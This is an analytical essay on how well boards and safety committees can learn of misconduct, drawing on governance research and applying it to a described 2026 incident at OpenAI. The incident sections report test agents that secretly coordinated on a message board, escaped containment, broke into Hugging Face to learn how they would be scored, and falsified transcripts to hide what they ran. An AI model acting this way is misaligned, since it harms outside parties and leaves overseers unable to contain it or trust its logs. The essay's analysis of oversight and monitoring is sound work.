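Executives whom regulators blame for misleading investors nearly always lose their jobs. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracks all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28%, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. Many also paid fines, lost money on their shares or faced limits on their future employment. Executives were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed.

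An earlier study, *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud* (Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff, 1999), found little evidence that companies suspected of fraud or charged with it replaced more senior managers and directors than other companies did. Simple comparisons showed some evidence of higher turnover, but it disappeared once the study allowed for other differences between the companies.

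Jonathan Karpoff worked on both studies, and both can be right because the later one followed the individuals whom the authorities blamed, while the earlier one measured turnover among senior managers as a group. Most of those managers may have had nothing to do with the fraud, and some of the companies were only under suspicion. The 93% should also be compared with ordinary turnover, because enforcement can take years and some of these people would have left anyway. At the 12% a year that Jenter and Lewellen found for chief executives in ordinary years, 47% would be gone after five years.

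At the rate Jenter and Lewellen found after misconduct, 21% a year, about 69% would be removed in five years, which falls between the two results. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2004) also disagreed with the 1999 study, finding that 60% of companies that corrected their accounts in 1997 or 1998 lost a top manager.

The penalties may have become lighter since then. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants, describes research on 237 cases of misconduct between 2003 and 2015, when changes in enforcement had eased the consequences for executives.

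An executive who misleads a safety committee probably risks much less than the people Karpoff and colleagues followed. Government investigators pursued those people, and detailed financial reporting rules make a false statement easier to prove. If a board reaches a conclusion in private, a future employer can treat it as one side of a dispute. Microsoft offered Altman a job within three days of his dismissal.

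### What directors lose by acting, and by failing to act

Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, found that shareholders penalize directors who dismiss a chief executive. They studied outside directors who had taken part in a dismissal at one company while serving on the board of another, and looked at how the second company's shareholders voted when the director next stood for re-election. They chose that vote because the first company's troubles should have had little effect on it.

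Shareholders normally withheld 6.1% of their votes from a director. After a dismissal elsewhere, that share rose by 1.2 points compared with other directors in the same industry and year. Directors still won easily, but the increase was larger than after most other kinds of bad news:

| Event at the director's other company | Increase in votes withheld (points) |
|---|---|
| Correction of published accounts | 0.5 |
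| Shareholder lawsuit | About 0.9 |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | 1.2 |
| Bankruptcy | 2.4 |

The directors' chance of losing at least one board seat within a year also rose by 7.6 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 13.1%. They lost seats mainly at the company that had dismissed its chief executive. Over five years, most made up for this with new seats, but at smaller companies. Some directors may have left by choice, so the votes are better evidence of what shareholders thought.

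Directors who had dismissed their chief executive lost more votes even when von Meyerinck and colleagues compared them with directors of companies that looked equally likely to do so but had not. The difference was about the same size as before, which suggests that shareholders were not simply punishing directors for the poor results that led to the dismissal. Their explanation is that shareholders saw the dismissal as a sign that the board had supervised the chief executive badly and acted too late.

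The details fit this explanation. Directors lost votes over dismissals that followed poor performance, and lost twice as many when the company had no permanent successor to announce. They lost none over dismissals in a chief executive's first three years. Von Meyerinck and colleagues later gave Intel's removal of Pat Gelsinger as an example of a late and poorly prepared dismissal, noting that the board acted out of frustration with slow progress and had to appoint two interim chief executives.

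Directors also lost no votes over dismissals that poor performance did not explain. These dismissals are the closest to those a safety board might make, so the finding is mildly encouraging. But they made up only about 12% of the 206 dismissals, or roughly 25 cases, and there is no indication of how many involved honesty. Directors did not gain support in any of the groups.

Directors seem to lose less by failing to act. They lost about 0.9 points on average from a shareholder lawsuit, and Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of serious accounting errors come to light. If a director ignores a fraud that has a one-in-three chance of ending in a lawsuit, the expected loss is 0.3 points, a quarter of the average loss from a dismissal. This comparison is rough because the 0.9-point average includes directors who had no warning. A director who demonstrably ignored a warning would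 presumably lose more.

Marcel and Cowen (2014), in *Cleaning house or jumping ship?*, note that outside directors are more likely to leave after a fraud becomes public, either because the board wants to restore the company's reputation or because the directors want to protect their own.

Shareholders do not elect the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trustees, so shareholder votes matter less to them. Both groups should be freer to act than the directors in these studies, although a public failure could still damage their reputations.

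### Hewlett-Packard and Mark Hurd

In August 2010 the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) forced out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, while its results were good. HP had investigated a contractor's harassment complaint and found no breach of its harassment policy, but said Hurd had broken its standards of conduct, partly through inaccurate expense reports. HP's shares fell about 8% on the next trading day, and its competitor Oracle hired Hurd a month later.

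*Should more CEOs be fired?* (Bloxham, 2011) called the removal a courageous act that put the directors' own jobs at risk. Léo Apotheker, the new chief executive, and Ray Lane, the new chair, asked for volunteers to resign from the board so that they could rebuild it with people they knew. Four directors left early in 2011, and Apotheker lasted less than a year as chief executive.

HP's decision to dismiss Hurd stood, even though some of the directors who made it later left the board. The board could cite expense reports, which outsiders could understand without knowing Hurd or trusting the directors' impression of him. His conduct was also unrelated to what made him successful, whereas a dispute about safety tests at an AI developer would be harder to separate from the business. If a chief executive withheld a test result to release a model on time, employees who benefited from the launch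 might side with the executive.

### Chief executives who come back

No one knows how often staff or investors reverse a dismissal. The large studies of turnover count departures but not how many executives later return, so the evidence is a few famous cases.

Steve Jobs, a co-founder of Apple, left in 1985 after its board took away his operating role. He came back in 1997, when Apple bought his next company. Apple had changed a great deal by then, so bringing him back was a new decision rather than a reversal of the old one.

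Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, is much closer to OpenAI's case. Its board dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of the founder, in June 2014. Employees stopped work, customers stayed away, and shelves emptied. At the end of August, Demoulas agreed to buy out the relatives who had opposed him and returned to run the company.

At both Market Basket and OpenAI, the staff could stop the business from working, and somebody with money gave them a realistic alternative to accepting the board's decision. Demoulas offered to buy Market Basket, and Microsoft offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. Two cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but both could clearly arise at a frontier developer, because it depends on researchers whom competitors are eager to hire.

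### Dismissing a successful chief executive without a public scandal

Reversion to the average makes dismissing a successful executive look more harmful than it is, just as it makes dismissing a failing one look more helpful. Suppose a company earns 15% on its assets, of which 5 percentage points are due to good luck. An equally able successor would earn 10% on average. Staff and investors would see returns fall by a third, and many would blame the directors.

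The benefits would be much harder to see. A more candid successor might tell the safety committee about a failed test, and the committee might then delay a release. The company would report lower revenue that quarter, but nobody could point to the accident the delay had prevented.

A safety board that dismisses an executive will therefore probably be unpopular for some time, and later results may not prove it right. The executive will probably find another powerful job quickly and may take colleagues along. Some directors may lose their seats even if the dismissal stands, as at HP. The decision would be easier to defend if the board had a willing successor and a documented false statement by the executive.

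Under the scapegoat theory, dismissing an executive for misleading the board is useful even if the successor is no more honest by nature, because other executives who see it happen have more reason to be truthful. This could help a safety board considerably, but only if the dismissal lasts. If the executive returns within a week, the others have less reason to fear the board than they had before.

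## What OpenAI's safety committee could have known about the 2026 agent breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were running as agents, meaning they carried out tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of its staff had noticed weeks earlier that this wasn't working, so the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might have been able to foresee the danger.

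### Who knew what, and when

The agents communicated by leaving messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. The table shows how far knowledge of this spread within the company. Its main sources are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The statement of 24 July comes from Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

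| Date in 2026 | What happened | Public evidence that executives knew | Public evidence that the SSC knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help. | None | None |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | None | None |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board. They advise that stopping the test is not required. | None | None |
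| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the server. Staff find signs that somebody has taken administrator control of it. | Leaders of incident response knew of the break-in but not of the message board. OpenAI has not said whether top executives knew. | None |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. | None. OpenAI has not said who approved this. | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | None | None |
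| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a worried customer. | None that they knew the cause. OpenAI had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face by the 17th at the latest. | None |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were probably responsible. | Yes. Staff reported regularly to executives once they knew the scope. | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. | Yes | The news was public, but no briefing is on record. |
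| 24 July | OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its review. | Yes | Yes, for the first time |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports. | Yes | Yes. OpenAI says its safety governance bodies, including the SSC, reviewed the response. |

"None" means only that nobody has published such evidence. The SSC's proceedings are confidential, so executives could have told Kolter about the server on 5 July without outsiders hearing of it. Not For Private Gain likewise said in September that it did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures.

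The entries for 27 June and 5 July are hard to reconcile. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported, on-call staff traced the June alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Eight days later the same server had failed, and the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know the message board existed. A research team had apparently seen it in May too, so people in at least two parts of the company seem to have known about it when those leaders did not.

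### Concealment or non-escalation

The public record supports the explanation that early warnings were not properly escalated. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident. On 17 July the company also asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data, which would have been odd if its security leaders had known who was responsible. It then publicly disclosed its role a day after discovering it.

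Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, however, and it is less damaging for the company to say that its staff missed the problem than that its executives knew and carried on. The company has not named the team that saw the messages in May, the leaders who didn't know about them, or whoever approved the restart. Its two accounts of 26 August also differ slightly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says "should have". Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That suggests the problem was fairly well known among staff, though not that any executive had heard of it.

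The days after 5 July are the most uncertain. By then, somebody in a position of responsibility knew that administrator control of an internal server had been lost during testing. If a top executive heard this, saw its importance and chose not to tell the SSC, the executive concealed it. If the executive thought it was an ordinary security fault that staff had fixed, this was another case of non-escalation. Public information doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the news reached a top executive at all.

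California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually help show who knew what, because it could bring out emails from May to July. Those would be much better evidence than OpenAI's own account. Proving the state's claim that the company knowingly tested models without adequate safeguards would not by itself show that any executive had heard of the message board, because OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards in these tests to measure what the models could do.

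### Why a right to executives' information would not have been enough

If Kolter had asked OpenAI's executives on 1 July whether any agents had been communicating without permission, and the news had not reached them, they would have honestly answered no. A law against lying to overseers would not have changed that answer, because they would have believed it. Kolter's right as SSC chair to see whatever the company shares with its board would not have helped either, since the executives could not have shared what they didn't know.

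The committee would have done better to ask the staff who had seen the messages, and OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general give the nonprofit reasonable access to employees. But those staff may not have been able to warn the committee because, according to OpenAI, nobody yet understood what the messages and the internet access implied for the company's ability to contain its models. A researcher might have accurately described an agent's odd behavior to a committee member without either of them realizing that it mattered.

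Between 11 and 19 July, as far as is publicly known, no one at OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company. They could have found out only through better monitoring. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour in later reviews.

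### What the committee could have asked for

The committee could have learned some useful facts even if nobody understood the message board. A list of every place where OpenAI ran its strongest models without chain-of-thought monitoring would presumably have included the cybersecurity tests, and a specialist could have asked why. OpenAI's test records also showed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. The company was about to give those tasks to a model trained to be extremely persistent, and they later made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The significance of this is easier to see in hindsight, but a machine-learning professor might reasonably have asked what a model that persistent does when it can't succeed honestly.

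The security incident that staff opened on 5 July was probably the committee's best chance to learn about the breach. If OpenAI had been required to report any such incident to the committee before resuming the tests, Kolter, then still its only machine-learning specialist, could have asked what the agents had been doing on the server. The on-call staff had known part of the answer since 27 June.

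The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that the details OpenAI has released strongly suggest the hack was foreseeable and avoidable. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that other critics in the industry blame many of the year's incidents on companies' security lapses. The coalition is right that OpenAI had grounds to pause for longer after its agents had taken over a server. But staff had closed the route they knew about, and the agents then used a separate, undiscovered flaw. On 7 July, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents would try to get out again, but it was much less obvious that they would succeed within a day and break into another company by the weekend.

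The committee would also have had to hear about incidents in time. OpenAI does not publish how often the committee meets, but suppose it met every 30 days and learned of incidents only at its meetings. A report written on 26 May would certainly have reached it by 11 July, 46 days later. The chance of reaching it by then would have been 14 in 30, or about 47%, for a report written on 27 June, and 6 in 30, or 20%, for one written on 5 July. An employee's report under California's frontier AI law could have taken even longer, because companies need only pass such reports to directors once a quarter.

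Finally, a complete list of running models is hard to get. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the family of models behind the incident was shut down. On 29 July OpenAI found another version from that family and shut it down too. If the SSC had asked on 24 July for a signed list of the models still running, it might have received a wrong one even though nobody was hiding anything. OpenAI was giving the problem its full attention by then, so its lists in an ordinary month are unlikely to be better.

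### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

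The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used that board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

This was serious work, but it can't show what executives knew. Its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training, including the messages of May. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July only, but the investigators' own account is the better authority. The investigators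 were studying the agents' conduct, and nobody had asked them to find out why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or whom those staff told.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called the terms extremely restrictive, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The comparison is a good one, because crash investigators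 interview the people who made the decisions as well as examining the wreckage.

The investigation also suggests how much work it takes to understand such an incident. If all three investigators worked eight hours on each of the six days, they spent 144 hours at OpenAI. That is well over half of the 242 hours a year that the average public-company director spends on board work, according to Spencer Stuart's survey. Even so, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They learned only on their third visit that a name belonged to one of the agents they were investigating and not, as they had thought, to a phase of those agents' project.

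The investigators' findings show a risk in relying on records instead of executives' word, because the agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. They succeeded in places in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. A log is hard information only if whoever writes it has no reason to falsify it, and these agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating.

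### The dismissal of three safety staff

About five weeks after the reports came out, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

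In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. It has not made the details public, but employers often withhold such details for legal reasons or to protect the people concerned.

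The three dispute this, each on different grounds:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter the three wrote, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was going on, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
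- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he discussed this with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The letter says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

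Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's Astra model is to monitor. They mention a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a written rule while following what colleagues treat as normal practice, particularly during an unprecedented investigation. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter describes rules that were changing from week to week. Dated copies of the policies, Korbak's messages to METR and the record of Wang's request to the IT department would settle much of this. The SSC could ask for all of them instead of judging whose manner was more convincing. Outsiders have seen none of them, so they have no good basis for choosing between the accounts.

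The dismissals may affect what the SSC hears even if OpenAI is right about every violation. An engineer whom OpenAI asks to help the next outside investigators will remember what happened to Korbak, and may answer their questions but volunteer nothing. Staff who are unsure of the rules are likely to say less than the rules permit. The letter's request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations seems sensible whoever is right about the past, and publishing the rules would be a small burden on the company.

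### Replies from the SSC and from government

The three addressed their letter to the SSC, to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and to its Mission Advisory Council. The SSC is not known to have replied publicly. Its silence is weak evidence of indifference, because lawyers would normally advise a committee not to comment on a dispute with former employees, and the SSC may have looked into the matter privately. It may also have more evidence than the letter and the company's denial. If Balesni did discuss his work with board members, whom the letter doesn't name, those directors know firsthand whether he had their support.

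One fear the three expressed in the letter, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, has not come true so far. On 16 November, the company named METR among its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Neither attorney general is known to have commented on the dismissals. California's lawsuit concerns the testing itself. By early December Congress had passed no law in response to the incident. The draft SAFE AI Act provides for testing models before they are used internally, and that provision might have covered the model that led the attack.

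OpenAI is best placed to say what the SSC knew, and it could do so in the annual public report on progress towards its mission that its agreements with the attorneys general require. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, but it is not clear whether OpenAI had published it by early December. Not For Private Gain asked that the report explain how OpenAI kept the SSC informed as it discovered each incident, how the committee responded, and what part the committee had played in the decisions that led to the hack. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review marking a year since the agreements, judged that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", mainly because the two boards overlap.

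Without revealing anything about its technology, OpenAI could usefully publish the dates on which it first told the SSC about the message board, the alert of 27 June and the loss of the server. It could also say whether the committee had a part in restarting work. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after saying the run was on hold.

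## Whether information rights, independent staff and outside assessors work

In late June 2026, an analyst with access to OpenAI's incident records might have told the SSC that agents were passing messages through an internal server. No AI company has publicly given its overseers such an analyst, so the evidence on whether one would help comes from other fields. Company boards, banks and clinical trials have tried several ways of getting better information to overseers.

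### Outside directors and the cost of information

It is hard to tell whether outside directors improve a board, because companies choose their own directors. A company in trouble may appoint outsiders to reassure investors, and a simple comparison would then make it look as if outsiders cause trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that had to appoint outsiders.

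The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the audit committees of listed American companies to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2000, 36% of the companies in the study did not meet that standard. By 2005, those companies had raised outsiders' share of board seats by about 11 percentage points more than the others had. Because the law caused this difference, the companies' earlier troubles should not distort the results.

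The study also used analysts' profit forecasts to estimate how hard each company was for outsiders to understand. A company counted as easy to understand if many analysts followed it and their forecasts were accurate and mostly agreed.

On average, adding outside directors made no clear difference, because gains at some companies offset losses at others. The table shows the estimated effect of a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of outside directors, or one more on a board of ten. The figures come from Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's 2007 draft, and the published ones may differ.

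| Cost of information | Return on assets | Market value relative to assets | Share return over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.9 points | +19% | +88 points |
| High | −3.9 points | −31% | −69 points |

The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size. They are suspiciously large for a single board seat, given that the average return on assets was about 15%. When Duchin and colleagues repeated the analysis without using the change in the law, the gain in return on assets at easily understood companies was only about a sixth as large. The period also began as the dot-com bubble burst, which may have hurt hard-to-forecast companies regardless of who sat on their boards.

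The study doesn't show that the SSC's independent members do more harm than good, even though safety at a frontier developer is about as hard for an outsider to understand as anything a board oversees. The study measured financial performance, so a committee that delayed a profitable but dangerous release would count as a failure on every measure in the table.

The study supports information rights only indirectly. It compared companies where information was already easy to get with companies where it was hard to get, and fewer than 2% moved from one extreme to the other between 2000 and 2005. It therefore can't show that giving outside directors more documents or an analyst would make them useful rather than harmful, although that is a natural reading of the results.

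### Banks with strong risk officers

Many banks have a chief risk officer, whose job is to limit the risks that traders and lenders take. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American banking groups on the strength of their risk controls. Groups scored higher if the risk officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

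Between 2000 and 2008, banking groups with higher scores took less risk overall, even after controlling for their size, profitability, governance and any lasting differences between them. They also had lower downside risk during the 2007–2008 crisis. The final version, published in 2013, extended the analysis to 1995–2010 and found that a strong risk function was associated with higher returns and less exposure to extreme losses.

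A cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut lending in the same year, and the drop in lending would then be wrongly attributed to the promotion. The study used statistical methods to try to rule out such explanations, but it had no change in the law to help separate the two effects.

A bigger limitation for AI is that these risk officers worked for the banks, not for the directors. The study therefore better supports raising the status of a company's own head of safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, than giving overseers their own staff. A chief executive can also remove a risk officer. Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank rescued in 2008, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied this, and an inquiry it commissioned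 from the accounting firm KPMG rejected his claims.

Banks can also measure much of their risk in money, and they have decades of data on how often borrowers default. A safety officer at a frontier developer has to argue about dangers that have rarely or never happened, and so might have less influence than a bank's risk officer with the same rank and pay.

### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

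The closest match to a well-designed safety board is the data monitoring committee in a clinical trial. In a double-blind trial, the patients, their doctors and the company paying for the trial don't know who is taking the new drug and who is taking a placebo. Someone else has to check whether the drug is killing people, and in large trials with serious outcomes the committee usually does this.

The members are part-time experts, typically a few doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician. They have no stake in the drug. The procedure usually works like this:

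1. Before the trial, the company and the committee agree a charter that says how often the committee will meet, what it will see and when it should consider stopping the trial.
2. An independent statistician, who plays no other part in running the trial, holds the list showing which patients are taking the drug. The statistician uses it to prepare a report that compares deaths and side effects in the two groups.
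3. The committee first meets company staff to discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. The staff then leave, and the committee studies the comparison with only the independent statistician present.
4. The committee recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial, without revealing more of the results than it must. The company makes the formal decision, but would find it hard to justify ignoring a warning about safety.

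The committee agrees its stopping rules in advance because repeated checking produces false alarms. If it looks at the data five times and accepts a one-in-20 result as proof each time, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, demands much stronger evidence early on. Let z be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, the usual measure of how much it could vary by chance. At look k of five evenly spaced looks, the trial can stop if z is greater than

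2.04 × √(5 / k)

The threshold is 4.56 at the first look, 2.63 at the third and 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Committees often require weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. They treat the rules as strong guidance and can depart from them, but a member who wants to continue after the threshold is crossed has to explain why it no longer applies.

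A committee that monitors a drug trial can know more than the company's executives do. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that its new cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, could be one of the most important of its generation. Two days later, the trial's monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the group not taking it. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day.

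A committee with its own data can also catch slanted reporting. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. Within a day, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said the trial's monitoring committee was concerned that the company might have used outdated figures. The committee had seen later results, which pointed to between 69% and 74%. AstraZeneca said the 79% figure came from a planned interim analysis, and days later it published an updated figure of 76%. The committee could object to even this small difference because it did not depend on the company's summary.

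An AI safety committee can't copy all of this. The trial's design kept the comparison of deaths from Pfizer's executives, so they had nothing to hide about it, but a frontier developer can't keep test results from its own engineers, who need them to improve the model. A trial also counts agreed outcomes in two groups that differ only by chance, while AI developers constantly invent new tests and often disagree about what the results mean. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a model may change every week. Finally, a monitoring committee has the backing of a drug regulator, which will eventually ask for the full data.

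The independent statistician is easier to copy. An analyst who works for the SSC could take results straight from the test database and present them with no executive in the room, and the members could still be part-time. The committee could also agree on stopping rules before anyone sees the results, such as pausing any release if a model disables its own monitoring in more than 10% of the trials in which it can. The misleading slide in the invented case of the switched-off log would not satisfy this rule, because the rule specifies which trials to count. But such rules cover only dangers that somebody anticipated, so they would not have covered a message board.

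### Inspectors who work on site

Another approach is to put outside experts inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors already work on the premises they oversee. Inspectors on site can follow up anything unexpected immediately, and the company can share sensitive material with them without sending it elsewhere.

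Inspectors based at a company can still miss serious problems if they rely on information the company prepares. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, had dozens of examiners based at JPMorgan Chase when the bank built up its "London Whale" trades. In 2013 a Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left data about those trades out of the routine reports the examiners relied on, and that the examiners had failed to follow up warning signs. The case does not show how often inspectors fail, because the Senate does not hold inquiries into losses that examiners prevent.

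AI companies have a stronger reason than most companies to give outside assessors early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

### From Altman's pledge to OpenAI's protocol

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company under an agreed protocol. Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. This was a much larger commitment than companies had made for earlier reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared models and private information with METR and then approved which of the private information it could publish.

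Evaluators quickly tried to make the promise more specific. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter with dozens of signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked for the same access that a company's own risk assessors have, unhampered access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). OpenAI then published its own list of four areas and seven principles. These included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

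On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors and the protocol for their work. The table draws on their announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
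| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A separate test of monitoring software has preliminary agreement. |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report and plans for a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

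All four projects are substantial, but they study models and the tests or safeguards around them. None is meant to check what executives told the SSC against the company's records. They could expose concealment only as a by-product, for instance if Transluce described a failed test that the committee had never heard of.

OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see "select" internal tests, many transcripts and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for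 more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. If OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce sees, Transluce should be much better at spotting a badly designed test than at noticing that OpenAI left one out.

The people Transluce sends also need approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because they will handle unreleased models. But a conflict of interest can be a matter of opinion, so OpenAI could misuse the screening to keep out a known critic.

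**Talks with employees.** Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

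The rule about confirmation keeps unfounded gossip out of public reports, which is fair to the company. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend because it discourages employees from coming forward unprompted, as one did to tell Tasha McCauley about the India test. An engineer who has to go through the company before talking to an assessor will probably not bring up anything awkward.

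Transluce can report directly to the SSC, but it must first raise disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the SSC, and if that fails, it can go straight to the SSC. OpenAI's protocol has a section on oversight and disputes for the whole programme, but Transluce's terms are the clearest public account of how an assessor can reach the SSC.

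That route is better suited to disputes about access than to emergencies. If an assessor found on a Monday that a model had tampered with its logs, they might need to reach Kolter before a release on Thursday, and having to start with the company's contact could use up those days. Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating serious or unresolved concerns to the board or to a body such as the SSC or Anthropic's Trust. If everything else fails, they want particularly serious concerns to go to the government.

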